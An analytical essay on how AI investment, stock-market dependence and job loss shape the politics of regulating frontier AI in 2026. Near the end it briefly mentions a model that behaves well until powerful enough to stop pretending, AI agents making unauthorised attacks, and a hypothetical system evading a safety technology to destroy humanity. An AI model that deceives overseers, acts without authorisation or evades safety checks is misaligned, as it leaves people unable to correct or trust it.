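At the start of 2026, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, planned to invest a combined total of at least $640 billion that year. The total rose to about $725 billion after their first-quarter results and as much as $745 billion in July. By the end of October it was $720–740 billion, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*. That is a little over 2% of America's annual output of roughly $32 trillion. Some of the money goes to sites abroad or to things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. But many other companies also invest in AI, and Townhall's *Adam Schiff Just Sent AI Companies a Pretty Harsh Message* (2026) puts the whole industry's 2026 investment at almost $1 trillion.

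However, economic growth depends on how much investment rises, not on its level. In the third quarter the four companies invested $207 billion, up from $113 billion a year earlier, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. The $94 billion increase equals about 1.2% of quarterly American output, and would have added about that much to annual growth if the companies had spent all of it on American goods and labour.

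Spending on AI equipment adds less to American output than its size suggests, because much of the equipment is imported. When a company buys a $1 million server made in Taiwan, investment rises by $1 million, but so do imports, which statisticians subtract, so output does not change. Estimates of AI's contribution to growth therefore depend heavily on whether economists subtract imports. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of American growth in the first half of 2025, without subtracting imports. Goldman Sachs economists did subtract them and put the contribution of AI investment to growth in 2025 at close to zero. Furman cautioned that without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower, which would probably have produced some growth elsewhere.

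AI investment adds directly to economic growth only when it rises, so the companies have to keep increasing their spending to keep contributing. *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (LaC News24, 2026) reports a Bank of America estimate that the largest data-centre operators could invest up to $1.16 trillion in 2027, which would leave them about $163 billion short of cash. A rule that held investment at this year's level would remove AI investment's direct contribution to growth.

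The stock market may matter more than construction. In late 2025, JPMorgan analysts found that 30 AI-linked companies made up about 44% of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. Around the same time, the economist Gita Gopinath, formerly second-in-command at the International Monetary Fund, estimated that a crash as large as the one in 2000 would cost American households about $20 trillion. Both figures predate the market's movements in 2026, so they indicate only the rough scale. The richest tenth of households own close to nine-tenths of all household-held shares. But most American adults have some money in shares, often through a retirement account, so many voters who distrust AI have a reason to fear a fall in AI stocks.

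Officials react to the investment losses they expect, whether or not their expectations are correct. A minister who has read only Furman's figure will fear a fall in AI investment much more than one who has read only Goldman's. Kalaitzake quotes Woll's similar point that structural advantage "depends on perceptions" and is more than a material fact.

### How officials weaken a rule before anyone lobbies

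Suppose officials draft a rule requiring six months of independent testing before any frontier model is released. Before they publish it, economists at the finance ministry guess that it would lead companies to postpone or move abroad $36.5 billion of investment, 5% of the $730 billion planned. That is only about 0.1% of American output, and less after allowing for imports.

Then someone asks how the rule would affect the stock market. If investors took it as a sign of more to come, and American households lost $2 trillion and cut their spending by three cents for each dollar lost, spending would fall by $60 billion. The officials now have two reasons to expect slower growth in an election year, so they shorten the test to 30 days and publish that version. The companies may never learn that a longer test was considered. They may still lobby against the 30-day test, and a researcher who counts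 lobbying meetings would record only this later, smaller dispute.

The mechanism can fail at several points. Investment may not respond to regulation as much as officials fear. The companies' investment plans barely changed between July and October, despite several incidents and much talk of regulation during that time. Fitzgerald attributes the only cut, $5 billion at Microsoft, to other firms delivering computing capacity late. But this is weak evidence, because investors had little reason to expect a binding federal rule in 2026.

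Officials could also count the investment that a rule protects, since a severe attack using an advanced model might frighten investors far more than a testing requirement would. But the rule's cost comes soon and officials have an estimate of it, while the disaster may never happen or may happen during someone else's term.

The effect also depends on which rule is proposed. A duty to report incidents takes up some of a developer's staff time and has almost no effect on where it builds data centres. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July, would require developers of the most capable models to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept review by independent organisations. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the Democratic congressman Sam Liccardo names disclosure, transparency and outside audits as measures that both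 large developers and safety advocates support. Structural power is therefore little obstacle to these measures, but it is a serious obstacle to a long pause, which is meant to stop companies from doing what they are investing in.

### Competition between countries

Officials worry about losing investment partly because it can move to another country. Suppose a testing rule would cost a country $10 billion in lost investment if its main rival adopted the same rule, but $50 billion if the rival did not. If each government values the extra safety at $30 billion, both would gain from adopting the rule together, but neither will adopt it first. This can happen even if voters in both countries want the rule.

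The strength of this effect depends on which activity the rule covers. A company can avoid a country's restrictions on building data centres by building elsewhere. But if the country requires tests for every model sold to its residents, the company can avoid them only by giving up those customers, wherever its data centres are. Large markets such as the United States and the European Union can therefore regulate sales with much less fear of losing investment than they could regulate construction.

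American political debate usually combines the economic and military arguments about competition with China. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations writes in *The Coming AI Backlash* that Washington has tended to resist regulation to protect competitiveness. He considers this self-defeating because delay lets public anger build until a crisis produces hasty rules that protect Americans too little and still damage the industry. He would rather widen the American lead by denying China advanced chips and the machines that make them, so that the United States could regulate at home without losing that lead.

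McGuire's plan would reduce one source of structural power, but it requires politicians to agree that the lead is big enough, and a company that dislikes a rule can always claim it is too small. Export controls also reduce chipmakers' sales, so they face some of the same resistance from investors as the domestic rules they are supposed to make possible.

### Trump's refusal to put on the brakes

In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies called on the American government to "pace the frontier". Trump refused. He called fears about AI a hoax and data centres the "oil of the next 20, 25 years", according to Financial Express' *Trump's 'next oil' boom targeted in new US bill* (2026). On 26 September he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and three days later vowed never to "stifle" AI, AP reported.

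His belief that the industry drives the stock market explains his refusal better than lobbying alone does, because prominent companies were publicly requesting what he refused. The oil comparison fits this explanation well, since it treats AI as a resource that the whole country depends on.

Other explanations fit too. Some of the industry's leaders were financing the campaign for light rules at the time. Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'* reports that House Democrats alleged in a resolution that the White House's AI and cryptocurrency czar was personally invested in at least 449 companies tied to AI. Trump also dislikes regulation in industries that matter much less to the stock market. Investment is probably a large part of his reasoning, but we can't tell from his speeches how large.

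That month, the House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act by 417 votes to 3. Under the bill, state utility commissions would have to consider making data centres that draw more than 100 megawatts pay the full cost of supplying them, but would not have to adopt the idea. Seven large technology companies had already pledged in March to cover such costs. It was the only AI bill scheduled for a vote that week, a little over a week after the AI researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about existential threats. Legislators from both parties were willing to shift the cost of the AI boom away from households, but they did not vote on anything that might slow it.

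### Europe's delay and Britain's missing bill

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is much stricter than anything in American federal law. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before some of the Act's most demanding duties were to begin. Those duties concern high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Suppliers must, among other things, manage the systems' risks, document how the systems work and make human oversight possible.

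| Duty under the AI Act | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in fields such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material | None (new) | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties on developers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |

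Competitiveness was one of the main arguments for the delay. Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, had warned in a 2024 report for the European Commission that Europe was falling behind the United States and China, partly because of heavy regulation. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main duties. The Commission at first ruled out any delay, then proposed one in November. It did so partly because the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, and firms would otherwise have had to comply without them.

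This shows that officials found the investment argument persuasive, but it is poor evidence that they weaken rules before anyone lobbies, because companies lobbied openly and at length. Lobbyists are more effective when they can point to a loss that officials already fear, so instrumental and structural power worked together here.

The Omnibus spared the part of the Act closest to frontier safety. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models still have to assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. One likely reason is that the high-risk duties affect thousands of European firms, which European governments depend on, while the duties on the most capable models affect a few mostly American developers. Structural power varies by firm and place, a point also made by Dorothee Bohle and Aidan Regan's research on Hungary, which Culpepper (2021) describes in *Quiet Politics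 in Tumultuous Times*. Viktor Orbán's government bargained with German carmakers, on which Hungary's growth depended, while it imposed punishing taxes on foreign banks.

Before the 2024 election, Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. Ministers expected to publish a bill within months. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that they had postponed it, partly because they feared the bill would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. That September, American technology firms promised to invest £31 billion in the country. A government update on AI policy in September 2026 still listed no bill on frontier models.

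The British case is closer to Lindblom's account than the European one, since ministers' worry about investment seems to have stopped the bill before it reached Parliament. But ministers also wanted good relations with the Trump administration, which opposes foreign regulation of American technology companies. Pressure from a powerful ally is different from fear that investors will leave, even when both lead to the same decision.

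Britain's treatment of its banks suggests that such decisions are not inevitable. Finance is far more important to the British economy than AI, yet after the 2008 crisis David Cameron's coalition government imposed harsh structural reforms on the largest banks. According to research by Scott James that Culpepper cites, once the banks saw that the government would act, they stopped defending their common interests and each fought over the details that affected its own business. The crisis had made the harm of leaving banks alone obvious to everyone, and no AI incident has yet done the same for AI companies.

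### Divided companies and a watching public

The rival campaign funds showed that AI companies are already as divided as those banks became. HR NEWS points out that the backers of both funds have commercial interests as well as principles. An established developer may not mind a costly audit if it keeps smaller rivals out of the market.

Disagreement among AI companies most directly weakens their lobbying, because legislators hear contradictory claims about what a rule would cost. It can also reduce the companies' structural power, because when one large developer calls a testing rule affordable, officials have less reason to believe that the rule would drive investment away. However, Anthropic's opinion does not determine how Amazon or Microsoft would invest their hundreds of billions of dollars, and companies that disagree about audits still do not want AI spending to slump.

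Public attention also weakens the companies' quiet influence, as Culpepper's theory predicts. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) count 56 Democratic Senate seats now that the last races are settled, so an AI bill needs only four Republican votes to end debate. The investigations Democrats have promised would also cover chip exports and the industry's ties to the White House.

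But in this election, the public is paying attention mostly to data centres. Few voters follow how a bill defines a frontier model or who may qualify as an independent auditor, though such details can decide whether a law has any effect. The bipartisan package that includes the FRONTIER Act began as a 269-page draft, which its sponsors divided into 11 bills for different committees. Legislators rely on the industry's expertise for this kind of technical work, so a company that loses the public argument over whether to regulate AI could still get the provisions it wants.

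Culpepper also notes that populist parties in power are no less willing than other parties to make private deals with business. Public attention therefore has to continue after an election to affect the resulting law, but in the experiments on job-loss messages, even a change in opinion faded within two months.

### What a fall in the market would change

Governments depend on AI companies because investment and share prices have risen so much, so a decline might end that dependence. There were signs of a decline in the autumn. Finance.ua reports that the combined market value of large technology companies dropped by almost $900 billion after they published their third-quarter results. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together generated $36.4 billion in free cash flow (the cash left after investment) in the third quarter of 2025, but a year later they spent $45.2 billion more than they generated.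 In November the Nasdaq, the stock exchange where many technology companies are listed, had its worst week since 2020.

The White House urged federal agencies on 12 November to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents, just as investors were abandoning AI stocks, according to Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer's opinion piece *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*. The Senate passed a permitting bill that would make it easier to build data centres. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, who oppose the bill, call such measures a covert bailout, meaning help through looser rules, tax relief or protection from competition instead of cash. The timing does not establish the motive, since the administration favoured light regulation long before AI stocks fell. That preference less easily explains Trump's involvement with the chipmaker Nvidia. Lau and colleagues report that Jensen Huang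 resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November amid a scandal connected to chip exports, and was back 11 days later after Trump lobbied the board directly.

A falling market may give AI companies more influence at first, because officials are most afraid of losing investment when they see it leaving. Governments would become less dependent on the companies only later, if AI investment stayed low and growth came from elsewhere. By then the companies might need public money, and a government could demand safety conditions in return, though it might be too worried about the economy to demand anything. The bank rescues suggest that a government bargains badly if it waits until an emergency to decide what it wants.

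### The resolution against a bailout

On 29 October 2026, Representatives Greg Casar and Maxine Waters and 11 other House Democrats introduced a resolution opposing bailouts if the AI market collapses. It compares the AI boom with the housing bubble before 2008 and warns that a collapse could be as serious. It calls on Congress to refuse extra funds or "exceptional regulatory support" to companies and financial institutions facing insolvency because of stress in the AI market, and to help the Americans harmed by a collapse instead. It also opposes emergency lending and golden parachutes for executives. The resolution is a non-binding statement of the House's position, and according to HR NEWS, nobody has formally proposed a bailout.

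Senator Adam Schiff planned to introduce a Senate version after Thanksgiving. Some conservatives also like the idea. The October article in Townhall, a conservative outlet, argues that investors examine a company more carefully when they do not expect taxpayers to cover its losses. It also criticises OpenAI's offer of a 5% stake to the government, because the government, as a part-owner, would find it harder to let the company fail.

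Before a crisis, a government can easily promise not to rescue anyone, but keeping that promise is much harder once the crisis begins. Woll's account, as Kalaitzake explains it, treats the bank rescues as a game of chicken, in which two cars drive towards each other and the first to swerve loses. The banks won because governments believed the banks were too disorganised to swerve. A government could win the same game by making a rescue impossible, but investors know that a non-binding resolution leaves Congress free to vote for a rescue the next day.

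The resolution's phrase about regulatory support may matter more for AI governance than the part about money. A Congress that took the phrase seriously would refuse to suspend testing or liability rules to save a struggling developer. Suspending rules is the easiest help for officials to give, and it draws the least public attention. The resolution would not create any of those rules.

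## Whether economic pressure arrives in time

The shaping claim assumes an order of events. AI must disrupt the economy visibly, and legislators must respond, before companies and governments make the main decisions about advanced AI. The condition is

*V* + *L* < *D*,

where *V* is the date when disruption becomes visible, *L* is the time a legislature needs to respond, and *D* is the date of decision. If disruption becomes visible in January 2028 and a law takes 18 months, the law takes effect in July 2029. That is early enough for a decision in 2030 but too late for one in 2028.

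Disruption is visible once enough voters notice a change and blame AI for it, whether or not it has harmed them. Free Systems cites research by Ansolabehere, Meredith and Snowberg finding that voters judge the national economy by how people like themselves are doing, including their neighbours. This may explain why far more people change their votes in a downturn than lose their jobs.

The economic threat from AI can also become visible before any loss occurs. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that the expectation of advanced AI could cause a rupture in society before the technology arrives, much as a rumour of bankruptcy can ruin a sound bank. Governor Abbott's policy change before the Texas election fits this argument. The experiment on job-loss warnings counts against it, because the warnings did not change which policies people wanted.

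The time to legislate lasts until a rule binds someone. It includes drafting, votes, and the months an agency needs to write detailed requirements and hire people who can test a model. Having a bill already drafted shortens this time, and a hostile president can add years to it.

The date of decision is the last date on which a rule could change the outcome with tolerable downsides. It differs from rule to rule. A duty to report incidents is useful whenever it starts, but a duty to test models before release is useless for a model that anyone can already download. A pause in development can postpone the date, and a race between companies can bring it forward.

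### Why dangerous models may come before mass layoffs

An accountant keeps her job until her employer buys the software, connects it to the company's records and trusts the results. For accountants to lose work across the country, many thousands of employers have to do the same. But a single user or developer can cause a severe attack or accident, so a model can be dangerous long before it affects national employment.

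In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) expect AI to replace most office work eventually, but they list several things that could slow it down, including regulation, sceptical managers, high costs and union pressure. They also expect large firms to stop hiring junior staff first and to hold back layoffs until a recession or a bad quarter gives them a reason. In that case, job losses could build up for years without attracting much attention and then appear within a few months.

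Economists seem to expect unemployment to rise only slightly even if AI advances rapidly. Free Systems describes a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute in which economists expected unemployment of around 5%, or 6% in both 2030 and 2050 if AI progress was rapid. They disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how capable AI would become. Their forecasts of labour force participation in 2050 under rapid progress ranged from roughly 45% to 65%.

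The economic effect can also come first. A cheap chatbot could replace much of a call centre's staff without being able to help anyone build a weapon. In his newsletter *Threading the Needle*, Leicht sees a timing problem even in this case. He expects AI's effects on work to look like ordinary automation at first and to become far more serious later, so legislators who respond to the early effects may prepare for the wrong problem.

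### Capability and adoption in 2026

The research organisation METR measures the length of task that a model can complete half of the time, based on how many hours a skilled person would need. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) puts an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, though METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. When Drago and Laine wrote in early 2025, METR's data showed this length doubling every seven months. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, now puts the doubling time at between 4 and 4.5 months.

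Adoption has grown much more slowly than AI capabilities. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, finds that 18% of American firms used AI in some business function between November 2025 and January 2026, and that 22% expected to within six months. That expectation was about right. According to Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *TIME's 2026 Best Colleges Ranking*, an analysis of the Bureau's data by the office company WeWork found that the share rose from 17.7% in January to 21.7% in July, a 23% increase. At the AI Futures Project's rate, the length of task that models can complete would have grown more than two and a half times in the same six months.

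The Bureau changed its question in November 2025, so comparisons with earlier years can mislead. It had asked whether firms used AI to produce goods or services, and the share that did rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025, according to EIG, a research group. When the Bureau asked instead about use in any business function, the share was 17.3%. Poleg, who publishes a chart of the series, warns that this jump reflects the new definition rather than a sudden rise in adoption. Growth was still fast under the old question. The Federal Reserve (2026) calculates that the share rose by 68% in a year, though from a low base.

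The share of firms also counts a bakery with three employees the same as a bank with 50,000. When the working paper weights firms by number of employees, the share using AI rises from 18% to 32%. Among firms with at least 250 employees, it is 37%, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Workers report more use than firms do. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites a November 2025 survey in which about 41% of individuals used generative AI for work, some perhaps without their employer's knowledge.

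Modern Distribution Management's *Census* reports that firms mostly use AI for specific functions rather than company-wide. A company that uses a chatbot only to draft advertisements therefore counts as an adopter. We can't predict from the adoption rate when disruption will become visible, because firms that already use AI could replace many more workers by using it more intensively, without raising the adoption rate.

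### Three scenarios

To date a scenario, we can suppose that the main decisions are over once a model can complete a task that takes a skilled person a working year, or about 2,000 hours, because developers could then hand it much of the research on its successors. Growing from 16 hours to 2,000 takes about seven doublings. Counting from March 2026, when METR tested Mythos, models would reach that point between July and November 2028 at the AI Futures Project's rate, or around April 2030 if the length doubles every seven months. These dates assume the trend continues, which it may not, and the AI Futures Project's own forecasts use more than this one trend.

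The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a much later date. Its median expert sees an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will exist by 2100 and, if it does, expects it in 2050. The survey counts a system as AGI only if it outperforms a top professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so severe danger could come well before AGI. The Institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

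The table assumes that a law takes effect 18 months after disruption becomes visible, which is quick for Congress.

| | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of decision | September 2028 | April 2030 | 2050 |
| Visible disruption | November 2026 | June 2028 | Any time before mid-2048 |
| Law in force | May 2028 | December 2029 | Before 2050 |
| Margin | Four months | Four months | Up to two decades |
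| Deciding assumption | The current president accepts the law | Layoffs come before the 2028 election | A disruption large enough to notice happens at all |

In the fast scenario, the anger at data centres in the 2026 midterms counts as visible disruption. In the ChinaTalk interview, Leicht predicted that politicians would mostly avoid AI before the midterms, study how much voters had cared, and conclude that they had to act before the next campaign. AI got more attention in the midterms than he expected, but the new Congress could still behave as he predicts. Supporters of an AI law would need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto. If they have to wait for a new president, who takes office on 20 January 2029, the law will come at least four months late. It will come later still if Congress acts only on job losses and these do not appear until 2028.

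In the middle scenario, the 2028 election matters most. Free Systems guesses that a real backlash would begin once unemployment had risen by two percentage points and the public clearly blamed AI. Based on past elections, the president's party would lose about two points of the vote after such a rise, enough to have changed the result in 2024. Those estimates come mostly from ordinary downturns, though, and voters may react differently to layoffs in a booming economy. If the rise is visible by June 2028, both candidates have to say what they would do, and the winner can sign a law in 2029. If the rise becomes visible a year later, the law is not signed until December 2030, eight months after the decision.

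The slow scenario leaves plenty of time, but it may never produce the pressure. Unemployment of 5% would be one point above the current rate. The 6% that the economists forecast under rapid progress would just reach Free Systems' threshold, but it would take several years to get there. The gradual rise in unemployment that ended in 2025 led hardly anyone to name technology as the country's main problem.

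The choice of marker matters more than any of these assumptions. If the main decisions have been made by the time a model can do a month's work, rather than a year's, the fast scenario's date moves from September 2028 to about May 2027. A law prompted by the midterms would then be in time only if Congress passed it within months.

Governments could improve the odds by noticing disruption sooner and responding faster. Leicht suggests giving governments access to AI companies' data on how customers use their models, which would show well before official statistics whether AI was taking over whole jobs. Free Systems proposes that companies help to build measures with automatic triggers. A legislature could pass a rule now that takes effect when an indicator reaches a set level, which would remove most of the delay after a shock. Unemployment would be a poor trigger for frontier safety rules,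 because models can become dangerous while unemployment stays low, so a capability test result would be better.

### How people could lose their leverage

Economic pressure might also come too late, after governments have stopped needing the people who apply it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, makes an argument of this kind that does not depend on any AI system seizing power.

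The argument starts from the observation that governments and markets broadly serve people's interests, but not automatically. People keep them doing so partly through deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly without intending to, because governments and companies cannot function without human work and thought. For example, a ruler who mistreats everyone soon lacks willing soldiers, officials and taxpayers.

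If AI does this work better and more cheaply, competition pushes companies and governments to use it, even those that would rather keep employing people. This weakens the unintended protection, and with it the deliberate kind. Losses in one part of society also speed up losses in another. For example, people who earn less have less political influence, and a government that depends on AI companies is less likely to restrain them. Kulveit and colleagues think institutions could drift away from human interests in this way until people cannot bring them back.

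Drago and Laine make a similar argument about incentives. They say powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people's work and taxes are profitable, and because people can threaten those organisations' hold on power. Advanced AI removes the first reason. A government funded by AI companies has little financial motive to pay for schools, just as some governments with large oil revenues neglect their citizens. Economists call the poor record of many resource-rich countries the resource curse, and Drago and Laine call their version the intelligence curse.

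They also suggest that governments' dependence on company taxes could show whether it has begun. In 2022, these taxes made up 11.5% of the average government's revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil and Saudi Arabia about 75%. If rich countries' dependence on company taxes rose towards those levels, their governments would have much less financial reason to care whether citizens could work.

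But some oil states treat their people better than others. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Eibl and Hertog, who compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. The two countries had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute the generosity of rulers like Oman's to credible threats of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that such threats would work against a government with AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones.

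They consider Norway the better model because it was already a stable democracy with a capable civil service when it found oil. They cite research by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but countries that were already fairly democratic did not. The order of events matters here too, since institutions that can control a new source of wealth are easiest to build before the wealth arrives.

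### Votes, property, law and spending

People who do not work still have political influence through their votes. Governments spend heavily on retired people, who produce little that can be taxed, largely because they vote. But workers pay for most of this spending. If hardly anyone worked, the money would have to come from AI companies and their owners, who would have both a motive and the means to resist. Voters would still have influence, but they would have to overcome this resistance with less economic power.

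*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* concludes that humanity as a whole would probably not lose its economic power, though that power could become extremely concentrated. Its main argument against disempowerment is about property. If AI systems do the work but own nothing, the income goes to the humans who own the capital. If AI systems did earn money, governments could tax it at more than 50% and give the proceeds to people.

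That concession is enough to worry most voters. Share ownership is so concentrated that income from capital would do little for a typical family that had lost its wages. Defenders of Kulveit's argument add that property is safe only as long as the government protects it. Someone who loses their savings today can usually still earn a wage, but someone who lives entirely from investments cannot. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* mentions law only briefly, but law raises a similar problem. Courts and police keep weak people safe among strong ones, and this protection depends on who directs the police.

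Consumer demand might also keep companies responsive to people. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that even if AI produces most books and films, people still decide which ones succeed as long as they have money to spend. Drago and Laine reply that people without wages have little to spend, while companies can go on trading energy, data centres and robots with one another. Demand therefore protects people only if property or redistribution already gives them an income.

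Jedlička argues instead that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that slows it, such as protest and political conflict. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* similarly predicts that people will understand a gradual process better as it unfolds and will have strong reasons to stop it. The American votes on data centres show that people do resist. But resistance works best while governments and companies still depend on the people who resist, so it may not help much if it comes late.

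Most of that dependence remains. American unemployment is at 4%, and governments still rely on taxes from workers. AI that could replace most workers would have to be very advanced, so the main decisions about frontier safety would probably come before most people lost their leverage. The arguments of Kulveit and of Drago and Laine are therefore more relevant to who will control AI after those decisions than to whether a testing law can pass in 2027.

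AI companies' employees may be an exception. They have unusual influence over frontier safety because their employers need them, as the staff protests at OpenAI showed. If AI takes over AI research early, they could be among the first workers to lose their influence, just when their objections would matter most.

### Damage or practice

Early disruption is the most likely to create economic pressure in time, but it may leave governments less able to make good decisions. In the essay *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, Leicht argued that if human-level AI disrupts political institutions, they will be unprepared for the progress that follows. In another essay, Leicht warned against relying on wake-up calls, because nobody is prepared for how a large shock would reshape AI policy.

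The damage could come through lower trust in democracy, as in the experiments by Granulo and colleagues, or through hasty laws that are hard to undo. In the ChinaTalk interview, Leicht gives the example of Germany, where strong job protection suited an economy that made slightly better cars every year but later made it harder to move workers and investment into electric vehicles. A rule that suits the first wave of AI could likewise make it harder to adapt to the next. Free Systems predicts that bad populist ideas will win if no good ones are ready when the backlash comes.

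A small early shock could be useful practice, the argument goes, because governments rarely prepare for a disruption they have not yet felt. Free Systems points out that Franklin Roosevelt's advisers designed the New Deal, the American reforms of the 1930s, under pressure from strikes and from more radical politicians. Legislators could learn from an early shock how to question AI companies, and officials could gain a reason to collect data and hire technical staff. Those abilities would also help governments test frontier models. A county's experience of blocking a data centre would be much less useful for dealing with a dangerous model.

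The New Deal is an encouraging precedent, but the Great Depression also helped destroy democracy in Germany. Whether a shock is more likely to bring reform or democratic collapse probably depends on its size and on how strong institutions were beforehand. Free Systems adds that the New Deal was possible partly because the Depression had hurt the financial elite too, whereas an AI boom would enrich the people who oppose reform. Modest early disruption is therefore more promising than a sudden loss of millions of jobs.

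Political adjustment to the Industrial Revolution took most of a century, according to Free Systems. Even if a legislature passed a law within 18 months of an AI-driven economic shock, the law would apply to models that, at the AI Futures Project's rate of progress, could complete tasks about 19 times as long as the models that caused the shock could.

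## Using job loss to win limits on advanced AI

Some people who fear advanced AI have proposed using economic disruption to win limits on it. In *Automation and its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred (2025) argue that campaigners should let AI replace workers quickly, then use the workers' anger to win a ban on research into more powerful systems. Their paper responds to an earlier proposal to use AI accidents to build support for a ban.

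### Accidents as a route to a ban

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four ways humanity could survive AI, one of which is a worldwide ban on research that makes AI more capable. They see three obstacles to a ban: governments do not agree that AI threatens human survival, they want its benefits, and each expects its rivals to continue if it stops. Careful reflection might overcome these obstacles, or future AI systems might persuade people to stop the research. A serious accident might also overcome them by convincing governments of the danger and showing them all which capability to ban.

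Small AI accidents are likely but don't persuade people to support limits on AI, and the very large accidents that would persuade them are unlikely. An accident is also more persuasive if AI clearly caused it and a minor correction would not have prevented it. Cappelen and colleagues point to the Hindenburg disaster, which ended the development of airships, and to Three Mile Island, which made it much harder to build nuclear reactors in America although it injured nobody. But cars kill more than a million people a year, and governments have not banned them.

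Preventing one AI accident could allow a worse one later. In an invented case, an AI system in 2030 is capable of destroying a small city, but a safety technology stops it. Nobody intervenes, research continues, and in 2040 a more powerful system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. Cappelen and colleagues therefore want safety advocates to work on "accident leveraging", which means raising the chance that a given accident leads to a ban. For example, advocates would hold the whole industry responsible for an accident rather than one careless company.

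### The argument from automation

Sterri and Skjelbred keep the idea of exploiting harm but choose a different harm. Their argument has five premises:

1. A lasting ban on advanced AI research needs broad support, both to pass and to stay in force.
2. Accidents may not produce that support in time.
3. Rapid automation would cost many people their jobs, or lead them to expect it, and make them angry.
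4. Campaigners could direct this anger at the development of AI.
5. Labour movements could carry the demand across borders.

Some people conclude that advocates of a ban on advanced AI should allow automation to proceed, and perhaps speed it up, until anger over job losses is strong enough to help win the ban. They also count a temporary moratorium that buys time for safety research as a ban.

The argument's most secure premise is that limits on advanced AI need broad support. Many countries ban human reproductive cloning without a mass movement having demanded it, but cloning never promised large profits. A ban on AI research would have to survive repeated elections and continued pressure from investors.

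Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that accidents will lead to limits on AI, but their reasons are only partly convincing after the events of 2026. Their main concern is that there may be no serious warning, because a dangerous model could behave well until it was powerful enough to stop pretending. AI agents carried out unauthorised attacks that year, so some warnings do come, though a more deceptive model might still give none. Sterri and Skjelbred also think that companies will present a small accident as a fixable technical fault, and that a very large one may come too late.

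Job loss leads to anger at AI less reliably than the argument needs. The spread of robots shifted some voters towards parties that mostly campaigned against immigration or trade. Sterri and Skjelbred predict "anticipatory helplessness", in which workers do not retrain because they expect AI to take the next job too. They use this to explain how unemployment could become severe, but people who have given up on retraining may well give up on politics too, as experiments by Granulo and colleagues suggest.

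Workers who do blame AI may not want a ban on research. A translator who has lost her work to an existing model gains nothing from a ban on developing better ones. Such a ban would help the many workers whose jobs today's models cannot yet do, but a rule keeping AI out of their workplaces would protect them more directly. Sterri and Skjelbred themselves warn that limits on deployment would not stop dangerous research.

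International labour solidarity is the least plausible premise. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that discontented American workers have little influence over Chinese AI policy. If unrest led Europe to ban AI development, the United States and China could continue, and their faster growth would tempt other countries to abandon the ban. China also does not allow trade unions independent of the Communist Party. Sterri and Skjelbred expect a worldwide rise in unemployment to overcome these differences, but even a shared crisis would give each government a reason to protect its own industry first.

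Cappelen and colleagues know of no good example in which labour unrest led to a permanent ban on automation across a whole domain. The Luddites, English textile workers who destroyed machines in the early nineteenth century, failed to stop mechanisation. The closest to a success is New Jersey's law against drivers pumping their own petrol, which is still in force and which Cappelen and colleagues trace partly to worries about automation. But AI developers can move their research abroad to avoid a ban, whereas petrol stations have to be near the drivers they serve.

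### Their own objections, and whether the replies hold

Sterri and Skjelbred admit that their strategy is ethically dubious because it allows harm to workers for an uncertain benefit. But they argue that people generally accept automation as a permissible way to harm workers because it benefits almost everyone in the long run. For instance, a firm may replace workers with machines if it gives the workers proper notice.

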